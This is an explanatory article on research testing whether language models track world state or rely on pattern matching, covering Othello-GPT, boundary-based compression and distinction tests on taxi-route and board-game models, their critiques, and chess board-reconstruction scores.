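# Testing whether language models track the state of the world or match patterns

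## World states, world models and pattern matching

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Some texts follow a situation that changes, such as a game, a route through a city or a story in which people move objects. What can come next depends on the current state of that situation. Researchers have spent several years trying to find out whether language models work out this state or predict the text without doing so.

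The standard small example is Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It was not given the rules, the board or any indication that there were two players. After the moves E3 and D3, for example, it might predict C4, which is legal. In games held back from training, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training.

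There are two ways to explain this. The network may keep an internal record of the board, update it with every move and use it to work out where a disc can go. Or it may rely on regularities in the lists of moves, such as common openings or the tendency for corner squares to come up late. Enough of these regularities might produce legal moves without any record of the board. Kenneth Li illustrates the question with a story in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves, and after many games it starts calling legal moves too. Its calls alone don't reveal how it does this. Then one of the friends finds birdseed on the sill, laid out like the current position, and when someone shifts the seeds, the crow's next call fits the new arrangement. Some tests of language models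 similarly look for an internal record of the state, some change that record to see whether the output changes to match, and others rely on the output alone.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Black goes first. A legal move traps one or more enemy discs in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game ends when no legal move remains, and the player with more discs wins. In the example above, C4 is legal for Black because it traps a white disc on D4 against a black disc on E4. Both of those discs have changed colour since the start of the game, though neither square appears in the move list E3, D3.

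### States, histories and legal continuations

Othello has far too many positions to write out, so a simpler example is a lift in a building with four floors, numbered 0 to 3. The lift starts on floor 0 and has two moves, up and down, which each shift it by one floor. Down is illegal on floor 0 and up is illegal on floor 3.

This is a complete deterministic finite automaton. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses automata of this kind to represent the "world" behind a set of sequences. An automaton has a finite set of states Q, a finite alphabet Σ of moves, a starting state q₀, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and move. Here δ(1, up) = 2. Illegal moves lead to a reject state, and every move from there stays in it.

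The state is everything about a situation that affects what can happen next. In the lift example, the state is the floor, and in Othello it is the contents of the 64 squares and whose turn it is. A history is the sequence of moves so far. A continuation is a sequence of moves that could come next, and it is legal if every move in it follows the rules. The histories "up" and "up, up, down" both end on floor 1, so the same continuations are legal after both. Floors 1 and 2 are different states, even though the lift can go up or down from either, because "up, up" is legal from floor 1 but not from floor 2.

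State tracking means working out the current state from a history of changes, which always contains enough information to do so. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) applies the same framework to chess and notes that the model receives only the moves, which determine the final state.

A program could always name the opposite of the last move. After an up, the lift cannot be on floor 0, so down is legal, and after a down, it cannot be on floor 3, so up is legal. After the first move, this program always names a legal move without recording the floor. A perfect score for legal next moves therefore may not show whether a model tracks the state of the world.

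### What happens inside a transformer

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the same basic design as much larger language models. A transformer works on tokens, which in ordinary text are words or parts of words. Othello-GPT has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). The network's only task is to predict the next token. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the network's parameters over millions of examples so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

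The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Othello-GPT has eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The numbers computed in these layers are called activations. They vary with the input text, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

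Each layer reads the vector at a given position and adds to it, and this running total is called the residual stream. The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare it to a memory with addresses, in which attention heads write to some parts and read from others. The model computes the logits from the final version of the vector. If Othello-GPT has an internal representation of the board, that representation consists of activations.

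### Two senses of "world model"

The phrase "world model" causes a lot of confusion because people often use it to mean different things. The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition. It found the term applied to planners in reinforcement learning, video generators that don't represent actions, and language models that may or may not encode causes internally.

In the older technical sense, a world model is a simulator. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, a world model predicts the next state from the current state and a possible action, so that the agent can try out a plan before carrying it out. *From Tokens to States* (2026) writes this as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probabilities of the next state, and a distribution ρ₀ over starting states. It then shows that every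 language model fits this scheme if the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends the token to the text. That is correct, but it doesn't show whether a model tracks the board in Othello, because the "state" is only the list of moves. Under this reading, the program that names opposite moves for the lift would also have a world model.

In debates about language models, "world model" usually means something else, a representation of how things currently stand. Millière and Buckner distinguish the two senses in the first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). They point out that language models don't learn by acting in an environment, so the question is typically whether a model has internal representations that keep its text consistent with how the world is and how it behaves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give a deliberately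 minimal definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* It requires a simple function, such as a linear one, that recovers the state from the network's activations, but it doesn't require any ability to simulate actions. Two further conditions keep the definition from being trivial. An equally simple function must not be able to recover the state directly from the input, since the network would then have had nothing to compute. The state also must not appear in the output, since the task itself would then force the network to represent it. For the world model to count as causal, the representation must help determine the network's output.

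For most tests on language models, a world model is an internal representation from which one can recover the state of the domain and on which the model's predictions depend. Both conditions are necessary. In particular, a representation that the rest of the network does not use cannot explain the model's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues instead define recovering the world purely by behaviour. A model has done so if, after any history, the sequences it can generate are exactly the legal ones. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg reject this as a definition, with a good counterexample. A program could look up perfect tic-tac-toe positions in a table of every possible move sequence, and it would be odd to say that the table models the game. But such a table is feasible only for tiny games, so behaviour is better evidence about large domains than the example might suggest.

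In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks these senses. A look-up table contains answers only to the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery (a mechanical model with moving planets) also shows where the planets will be next month, and with a full gravitational simulator you can work out what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Mitchell places tracking who is doing what in a story at roughly the level of an orrery. An Othello board that updates with every move is at about the same level, well below a simulator.

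### What counts as pattern matching

Pattern matching, the rival explanation, means predicting from regularities in the text that do not depend on the state. People use the term for at least four mechanisms, and evidence against one may not rule out the others.

The crudest form of pattern matching is memorising whole sequences. The philosophical example is Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether memorisation could explain Othello-GPT's performance. They trained a fresh network on 20 million games that excluded C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree. On sequences that the network could not have memorised, its error rate was only 0.02%. Some of the board positions in those games can also arise from other sequences of moves, but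 the network's input contains only moves, not positions. Memorised games therefore do not explain Othello-GPT's performance.

Word associations are harder to dismiss, at least in ordinary language. A model may predict that a glass breaks because "glass" and "break" often occur together. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios in which the obvious association could mislead. In one, the coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and readers choose whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, since it isn't on the stove, and 79% of people chose correctly. When "stew" replaced "coffee", fewer than 1% chose correctly. Because people and models made similar errors, it is hard to treat such errors as proof that a system has no model of the world.

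A third possibility is that the model relies on many local rules. Mitchell describes the best-known case in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. In 2024 a group of student researchers looked at individual neurons in Othello-GPT and found what they called a bag of heuristics. One neuron's activation matched the rule that if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to a particular player. Another matched the rule that if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list of moves, then B4 is empty. Any single rule can be wrong, and some contradict each other, but together they give the right board almost every time.

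Shortcut algorithms reach an answer without going through the intermediate states. For the lift, subtracting the number of downs from the number of ups gives the correct floor after every legal history. Vafa and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Liu and others that transformers with few layers can represent any finite automaton, so a network doesn't need one layer per move to get the state right. "Shortcut" also refers to rules that merely happen to work on the training data. Mitchell gives the example of a network for judging skin lesions that associated rulers with cancer, because photographs of malignant lesions more often had a ruler in them.

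### Why the contrast is a matter of degree

These cases make it hard to separate tracking cleanly from pattern matching. Counting ups and downs is a shortcut, but it tracks the floor perfectly. The heuristics in Othello-GPT are local and piecemeal, yet they compute the board state. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also found that editing the board in the network's activations changes its moves accordingly. Mitchell thinks such a collection of heuristics is neither abstract nor easy to adapt, for instance to a 10×10 board. That seems a fair criticism of how the network computes the state, but it doesn't show that the network lacks a representation of it.

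One network can also contain both kinds of mechanism. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think many networks may, and suggest that an approximate fit to their definition of a world model is evidence for one that explains part of a network's behaviour. Studdiford and Lupyan found attention heads that responded to the relation in a scenario (north of or south of) and others that responded to incidental content (a painting or a mountain). Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced accuracy more than switching off the relation-sensitive ones, and made the models' answers less like people's. They conclude that models rely mostly on pattern matching for everyday reasoning of this kind, but they don't deny that the abstract representations exist. Their evidence from inside the networks does not cover the best performers, such as DeepSeek-R1, which scored 90% where people scored 71% and made fewer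 typically human mistakes.

The balance can shift during training too. Millière and Buckner describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It first memorised the examples. Then, while the memorised answers were still in place, it built a general method that represents numbers as rotations and combines them. The memorised answers faded only later, so partway through training there would have been no single answer to whether the model was memorising or computing.

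A pattern does not have to be shallow, either. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, report that language models can turn "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair", which no stored association with "zawk" could explain. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a scale that runs from merely memorising data to having a compact internal model that predicts well across many conditions, and places most real systems somewhere between.

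A model may track some things well, such as Othello discs, and others poorly, such as soup. It is therefore more useful to ask which features of the state a model represents, after which histories, and how much its predictions depend on them.

### Four kinds of overlap

Many of the tests measure how closely two things coincide. Researchers measure this for four quite different things, and a high score means something different for each.

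- Wording: how many words two texts share. A high overlap might mean that a model can get the right answer by comparing words, as did a 2019 system in Mitchell's account that judged whether one sentence implied another largely by the words they had in common.
- Circuit components: which parts of the network are active or do the work in two cases. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) takes two prompts that lead to the same state and divides the number of neurons active for both by the number active for either, so two sets of 40 neurons with 30 in common score 30/50, or 0.6. A high overlap might mean that the network handles both histories with the same machinery.
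- Representations: how similar the activations are after two histories. A high overlap might mean that the network has stored the same state for both, or only that the two texts look alike.
- Continuations: how far the sequences that a model allows after one history coincide with those it allows after another. A high overlap might mean that the model treats the two histories as interchangeable, which is correct if they lead to the same state and may be a mistake if they don't.

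## Comparing the continuations a model allows after two histories

Histories that lead to the same state have the same legal continuations, so researchers can check whether a model treats such histories alike and distinguishes histories that lead to different states. Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a test that requires only a model's outputs, not its activations.

### Why accuracy on the next move misleads

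A simpler test is to count how often a model's top prediction is legal. This has some justification, since Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the whole automaton if, after every history, it gives positive probability to all the legal next moves and no others. A continuation is legal exactly when each of its moves is legal in turn, so a model that is right about every next move is also right about every sequence.

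No real model is perfect, though, and a nearly perfect score proves little, as with the program that names opposite moves for the lift. The paper's example is cumulative Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns, as in the ordinary game, but continue until the board is full even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if that column has room. Suppose a program gives each column a probability of 1/7 after every history. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, each can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so in (1000/1001)⁷ of the states, or about 99.3%, no column is full and any guess is legal.

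Comparing only the next legal moves reveals very little here because different boards can allow the same moves for many turns. For one pair of boards in the paper, the shortest sequence that is legal from only one of them has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both.

### The Myhill–Nerode theorem, the interior and the boundary

A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode published in the 1950s guarantees that a separating sequence exists. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both, and equivalent histories belong to the same group. By the theorem, a finite automaton can describe the legal sequences if and only if the number of groups is finite, and the smallest such automaton has exactly one state per group. Any two states of that automaton therefore have at least one continuation that is legal from one and illegal from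 the other. For floors 1 and 2 of the four-floor lift, "up, up" is such a continuation.

Vafa and colleagues use the theorem to define two sets for any pair of states q₁ and q₂. The interior contains the continuations that are legal from both states. The boundary contains the continuations that are legal from q₁ but become illegal from q₂ at their last move. Swapping q₁ and q₂ usually gives a different boundary.

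Suppose the game is played on a smaller board with two columns, each two discs high. The history "1 2" leaves one space in each column, so the legal continuations are 1, 2, 12 and 21. The history "1 1" fills column 1 and leaves column 2 empty, so the legal continuations are 2 and 22. The interior is {2}. The boundary of "1 2" against "1 1" is {1, 21}, which excludes 12 because its first move is already illegal after "1 1". The boundary of "1 1" against "1 2" is {22}.

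### Precision and recall at the boundary

The test compares the true boundary with the one that the model's outputs imply. Write L(q) for the set of legal continuations from state q, and M(s) for the set of continuations that the model allows after history s. X \ Y means everything in X that is not in Y. Let B be the true boundary of q₁ against q₂. Let B′ be the model's boundary, which has the same definition but uses M(s₁) and M(s₂) for two histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to those states. The two scores are then:

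- boundary recall = |B ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B|
- boundary precision = |B′ ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |B′|

Recall is the share of true differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are true. Neither depends on the size of the interior, so the scores don't rise just because any continuation is allowed for long stretches.

In the two-column game, a guesser that allows everything has the same M after "1 2" as after "1 1", so M(s₁) \ M(s₂) is empty and recall is 0/2 = 0. Another program always names the column that the last move did not use, until the board is full. It allows 1 and 12 after "1 2", and 2 and 21 after "1 1". It reproduces one of the two true differences, the continuation 1, so its recall is 1/2. Its own boundary is {1}, which is a true difference, so its precision is 1.

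For distinction, Vafa and colleagues average precision and recall over pairs of different states. For compression, they use two histories that lead to the same state, such as "1 2" and "2 1". The true boundary, L(q₁) \ L(q₂), is then empty, so recall has no meaning and precision's numerator is always 0. If the model's boundary contains even one continuation, the pair scores 0. If it contains none, precision is 0/0, which they set to 1. The compression score is therefore the share of pairs for which the model's boundary is empty. The program that names the other column scores 0 on "1 2" and "2 1", because it allows 1 after the first history but not after the second.

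The guesser that allows everything would get a perfect compression score, since it treats all histories alike. Compression therefore means little without distinction. (The names can also cause confusion. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* uses "compression" for the overlap between sets of active neurons and "distinction" for one minus that overlap, so its scores are not comparable with these.)

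### Taxi rides in Manhattan

The main experiment uses a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, with a token at the end to mark arrival. The state is the current intersection together with the destination, which makes about 21 million states. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on three sets of routes:

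- Shortest paths: 2.9 million routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides.
- Noisy shortest paths: 31 million routes that are shortest after a random lengthening of the streets, which stands in for traffic.
- Random walks: 91 million routes that take a random street at each intersection.

All three models appeared to navigate well. Given origins and destinations that were not in the training data, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest.

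For the compression test, the researchers picked a state at random and two routes of equal length that reach it. They sampled 30 complete continuations from the model after the first route and checked whether every move in them also had a probability above 1% after the second. If any move did not, the pair failed. More samples could only reveal more failures, so the score is an upper bound. For the distinction test, they took 1,000 pairs of states, listed the true boundary up to five moves ahead and estimated the model's boundary from samples.

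The equal lengths matter because the random walks have at most about 99 moves, so the best prediction at a given intersection after 10 moves differs from the best prediction after 80. Once the length, intersection and destination are fixed, the rest of a random walk doesn't depend on how it got there, so an ideal predictor would pass.

| Training data | Legal next move | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
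|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The three trained models score similarly on the two older tests, shown in the first two columns. The two shortest-path models do badly on compression and distinction. The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly, but for half of the pairs of histories that lead to the same state, it fails to treat the two histories alike. These failures appear only over longer continuations, since its compression score was 100% when the researchers compared just the next move.

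The random-walk model did better than the noisy shortest-path model despite less training. Both had the same architecture and 1.5 billion parameters, but the random-walk model went through its 4.7 billion tokens once, while the noisy model went through its 1.7 billion tokens five times and still scored 0.05 on compression. Training on wandering routes seems to make a model learn about more of the map.

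### Reconstructed maps and detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes. They generated routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and used an algorithm to reconstruct the streets, keeping the real intersections in place. Where a route is valid, the algorithm draws the real streets. Where a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, it adds the false street that fits the most subsequent moves. Although this method favors the models, the random-walk model's map still had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the roads below.

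A model with a perfect map might also produce a messy drawing if it occasionally wrote down the wrong direction. To check this, the researchers took valid routes and randomly changed directions at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one than the model's was. This rules out isolated slips as the explanation, but not clusters of errors, which could occur if the model lost its place and continued from the wrong intersection.

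The detour test is closer to a practical task. As the model gives directions, the researchers sometimes replace its move with another legal one, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that are still valid when the replacement is chosen at random.

| Training data | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
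| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

In a harsher version, the replacement is the legal move that the model ranks lowest. The random-walk model still completed 93% of its routes when half of its moves were replaced this way, and 51% when three-quarters were. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* reported that detours made all the navigation models fail. That is fair for the two shortest-path models but misleading for the random-walk model, which completed every route at a detour rate of 10%. This resilience is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has only a jumbled map of impossible streets to work from.

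### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. In a detour test, with 10% of moves replaced at random, the model trained on random games finished 97% of its games legally, and the championship model finished 5%.

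The random-game result shows that a transformer trained only on moves can pass the test. According to MIT's report, Keyon Vafa attributes this to random players making the full range of moves, including bad ones that champions avoid. That is plausible, and the taxi results support it. But the random-game model also had far more games to learn from, so the Othello comparison alone can't separate the effect of more varied moves from the effect of more games.

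The researchers then tested general-purpose chat models on puzzles about three people in three seats. The model reads statements such as who is in seat 1 or who sits two seats away from whom. The state is the set of seating arrangements that are still possible, and a new statement is legal if it fits at least one of them. The researchers couldn't see these models' token probabilities, so they asked each model to reason step by step and judge whether a statement was possible. To test compression, they used two lists of statements that leave the same arrangements possible, followed by up to five further statements. The pair failed if a model accepted any of these further statements after one list but not after the other.

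GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. Llama-3 70B solved 98% of these puzzles and scored 0.25 and 0.57. The best compression score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B, although the paper's text says no model exceeded 40%. None of the eight models scored above 0.57 on distinction recall.

The models are more consistent than these scores suggest. If a model's consistency on each statement were independent of the others, a score of 0.21 over five statements would mean that it gave the same verdict about 73% of the time, since 0.73⁵ is about 0.21. That is still poor for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements. No one appears to have published a rerun with chat models from 2025 or 2026, so the scores describe models that are now well out of date.

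### What counts as allowing a move

A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability. Taken literally, it allows every continuation, so the test needs a cut-off. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the choice of cut-off is ad hoc. Vafa and colleagues tried several, with these results for the random-walk taxi model:

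| A move counts as allowed if | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| its probability is above 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| its probability is above 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| its probability is above 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| its probability is above 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| it is among the likeliest moves that together make up 99.9% | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

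(The compression score at 1% differs slightly from the main result because these runs used fewer samples.) The paper concludes that the models are incoherent at every setting. This is convincing for the shortest-path model, whose distinction recall stays below 0.30 at all four probability cut-offs. It is less convincing for the random-walk model, which scores 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97 at a cut-off of 0.01%. It would be odd to describe a model with those scores as "very far from recovering the true street map", as the paper does. The model is imperfect at every setting, but the degree depends heavily on the cut-off, which the theory does not specify.

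A low probability may also mean that a move is unusual, not that it is illegal. Balogh and Jelasity point out that training on next tokens gives a model no way to separate illegal moves from strategically bad ones. If champions never play a certain legal move, a good predictor of champions should give it a probability close to zero, and the test then counts it as rejected. This lowers distinction recall, because some legal continuations on the true boundary will be missing from the model's boundary. The championship model's recall of 0.27 may be low partly because the model accurately predicts how champions play.

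This should affect compression less, because a bad move is bad whatever order the earlier moves came in. But a clumsy opening is evidence of a weak player, and weak players move differently from strong ones in the same position, so even an ideal predictor of human games could fail some pairs. Random games and random walks avoid this problem.

The detours are the best reply to the objection. If the championship model tracked the board and only gave some legal moves a low probability, it could still play legally after someone else made one of those moves. Instead, it soon makes illegal moves. Vafa and colleagues also reduce the problem in the taxi tests by using only histories in which the model gives each move a probability above the cut-off.

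### What a failed pair shows

Another concern is that compression is strict. Suppose each of the 30 continuations has 60 moves, so that a pair involves 1,800 checks. If the checks were independent, a model that gave different results after the two histories on one move in 2,600 would fail half of its pairs. It would score the same as a model that was completely wrong about half of all intersections and completely right about the rest. Vafa and colleagues found that the shortest-path model's score fell only from 0.14 with 10 continuations to 0.10 with 30, so strictness does not explain that model's low score. They do not report this comparison for the random-walk model, where it would matter most.

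Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the original random-walk model to find out why pairs of routes fail the compression test. Of the 146 pairs they examined, 94 failed. In every pair, including the failures, they could read the correct shared intersection from the model's activations at the end of both routes. The failures therefore arose later, during the continuations, and not from confusion about where the routes met.

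Their next experiment is the strongest evidence for this. They took 60 pairs of 12-move routes, with both routes in each pair ending at the same intersection, and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.167 when it was 61 to 99 moves away. Illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. The correct intersection was readable after both routes in 419 of the 420 combinations of pair and distance. If the score mainly measured whether the model recognises that two routes end in the same place, it should not fall this far when the routes stay fixed.

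Beckmann and colleagues give the same explanation for the strange maps. The 6,400 pairs of intersections behind those maps are typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. On long rides with the goal still far away, the model's internal signal for its current position weakens, signals for other intersections interfere, and the model may take a turn that is legal at a different intersection. Situations with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 still to go accounted for 0.1% of training. In the researchers' own rerun, they made up 5.4% of the situations that arose but 57.4% of the cases in which a ride left the street map. A single forced detour does little harm, but repeated detours carry the taxi away from its goal and into these unfamiliar situations.

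When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691 and the share of successful rides in the harshest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their account that the model has a good map but loses its place, although almost a third of the pairs in the compression test still failed. The model also still fails under the definition that Vafa and colleagues use, which concerns the sequences a model can generate, because a model that loses its place sends taxis down streets that don't exist even if its map is good. But the reply does undermine the inference from those errors to an incoherent map.

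The reply doesn't apply to the models trained on shortest paths, whose low compression scores do seem to reflect poor tracking of the taxi's location. With the random-walk model, Beckmann and colleagues could identify 99.6% of intersections correctly at least 90% of the time, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on shortest paths and 17.1% for the one trained on noisy shortest paths.

High scores can also mislead. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller model on random walks and measured a compression score of 0.404 after 200 steps, when only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets. The score fell to 0.000 by step 1,500 and rose again only as the model learned to navigate. The barely trained model was allowing the same wrong continuations after both histories, much as the Connect-4 guesser does.

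Distinction has a different weakness because the test picks its pairs at random. According to Beckmann and colleagues, the most common set of legal moves applies to only 9.6% of intersections, so two intersections picked at random differ in their legal next moves more than 90% of the time. A score of 1.00 on such pairs doesn't show that a model can separate intersections that look alike for the next ten moves, the difficulty cumulative Connect-4 was meant to expose.

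### Newer taxi models

Several groups have trained new models on the random walks. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) made six passes through the data instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. Ordinary next-token training gave a compression score of 0.65. They also trained a network to predict its own next internal vector as well as the next token, which encourages it to summarise the history in a form it can update move by move. This raised the score to 0.71, and the reconstructed map had fewer false streets, most of them local.

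Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test code on the released models from that work and measured 0.523 and 0.556. The reason for the gap is unclear, but it is much larger than the improvement from 0.65 to 0.71, so small differences in scores between papers probably mean very little.

These models also weaken the link between a model's compression score and how well it handles detours. Vafa and colleagues found that the model with the best scores also handled detours best, and they took this as support for their scores. In Teoh and colleagues' results, a method called JTP, which predicts several future tokens together, scored only 0.32 on compression. Yet it completed 87% of its routes when three-quarters of moves were replaced at random, slightly more than the 85% for ordinary training. Another method that predicts several tokens ahead scored 0.64 on compression, about the same as ordinary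 training, and completed 95%.

Pushing histories together can even be harmful. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, using a linear model and two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Training the model to predict two steps ahead strengthened a step from A to D, which appears nowhere in the data. Because C and D both lead to E, the training signal for E reached both, and the model started to treat them as interchangeable, which improved compression but introduced an illegal shortcut. Their remedy is to train the network's predictions to match its actual later internal states, which they report improved the legality of routes on the taxi data.

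### Worlds without a known automaton

All of these scores require the exact set of legal continuations from each state. That set is known for a board game, a street map or a seating puzzle, but not for a news article. Vafa and colleagues call this requirement the main limitation of their work, but suspect that the core ideas carry over to richer settings.

Compression may be easier than distinction to test in ordinary text, because it requires only pairs of histories that lead to the same state, not a complete automaton. For example, if Ann puts an apple in a box and Bob then opens a window, the result is the same as if Bob had opened the window first. One could compare a model's predictions after both versions, although some differences wouldn't be errors, since the order in which a writer mentions events affects what they are likely to mention next. Testing distinction requires knowing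 what can't happen, which is harder to establish.

Balogh and Jelasity require only a procedure that lists the legal next moves after any history, which also covers worlds too complex for a finite automaton. They search for legal chess games that lead a model into an illegal move. They also require only soundness, meaning that the model generates only legal moves, even if it never generates some of them. They cite a 1967 result that no method can learn an exact match from examples alone, even for languages that a finite automaton can describe, whereas soundness is achievable under reasonable assumptions. By that standard, a perfect score on both compression and distinction may be the wrong target, though the scores can still show which of two models is closer to the truth.

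Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, takes a more theoretical approach to defining when two histories lead to the same state. The paper considers environments that an agent can only partly observe, and merges two histories if no agent with a given amount of memory and time could tell them apart by acting and watching what happens. For any fixed class of agents, this gives a unique smallest set of states, as the original theorem does for automata. The examples are small textbook problems, such as listening at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger, and there are no experiments on language models. The method extends the test to worlds with hidden information, but it still needs a full description of how the environment behaves.

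## Comparing the true state with the state a model writes out

A more direct test is to ask a model for the state. In chess, the model reads the moves and writes down the position, and researchers compare its board with the real one. They can count the errors or compare the legal moves on the two boards. Unlike the compression and distinction tests, comparing legal moves doesn't require a cut-off for which moves a model "allows", because the rules of chess determine both sets.

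### Asking for one piece at a time

An early version of this comparison tested single pieces. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained small transformers on games in a notation that gives only the starting square and destination of each move, such as f1b5. If the list of moves stops after "f1", the model has to name a square that the piece on f1 can reach, although the notation never says what that piece is. In training, the researchers also inserted a letter for the type of piece before some of the moves. In the test, they put a letter, such as N for knight, only at the end of the list, and took the model's next token as the square where it placed that type of piece.

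The test used 1,000 histories of 51 to 100 moves. After training on 200,000 games, the model correctly located a movable piece of the requested type 100% of the time when that type moved next in the real game, and 99.6% of the time for other types. After training on 15,000 games, the figures were 91.3% and 89.3%.

With 15,000 training games, the letters also raised the model's accuracy on legal destinations from 74.0% to 88.4%, even though the test histories contained no letters. With 200,000 games, they made almost no difference. Training a model to answer questions about the state can therefore improve the tracking that the questions are supposed to measure, at least when data is scarce.

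### Scoring a whole board by its legal continuations

*Tracking World States with Language Models* asks for the whole position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN). This is a single line of text that lists the contents of the board row by row, then whose turn it is, castling rights and a few other details. Write S for the true state, S̃ for the state that the model writes, and Aₘ(S) for the set of legal sequences of exactly m moves from S. The scores at depth m are:

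- precision = |Aₘ(S) ∩ Aₘ(S̃)| / |Aₘ(S̃)|
- recall = |Aₘ(S) ∩ Aₘ(S̃)| / |Aₘ(S)|

Precision is the share of sequences from the written board that are also legal on the real one. Recall is the share of sequences from the real board that are also legal on the written one.

Suppose the four-floor lift is on floor 1, but a model writes floor 2. At depth 1, both floors allow up and down, so precision and recall are both 1. At depth 2, floor 1 allows "up, up", "up, down" and "down, up", while floor 2 allows "up, down", "down, up" and "down, down". The floors share two of their three sequences, so precision and recall are both 2/3.

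Chess has too many move sequences to list, so the researchers start from one board, pick a random legal move at each step and check the result on the other board. This gives extra weight to sequences that pass through positions with few legal moves. For instance, going up from floor 2 leaves only one possible next move, so "up, down" is drawn half the time and the estimated precision is 3/4.

Scores fall quickly with depth because one illegal move disqualifies the whole sequence. If, at every step, a share p of the legal moves on the written board is also legal on the real board, the chance that m moves in a row pass is pᵐ. With p = 0.9, that is 0.66 after four moves and 0.35 after ten. In practice p varies, and a later move can remove an error. If the model's only mistake is an extra black pawn and a white bishop captures it, the same bishop move is legal on the real board, and the pieces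 on the two boards match from then on.

Very low scores are also hard to measure, since 500 random sequences may include none that pass. The researchers therefore estimate the pass rate at each step, using only sequences that have been legal so far, and multiply these rates. They calculate that the number of samples required then grows with the square of the depth, not exponentially.

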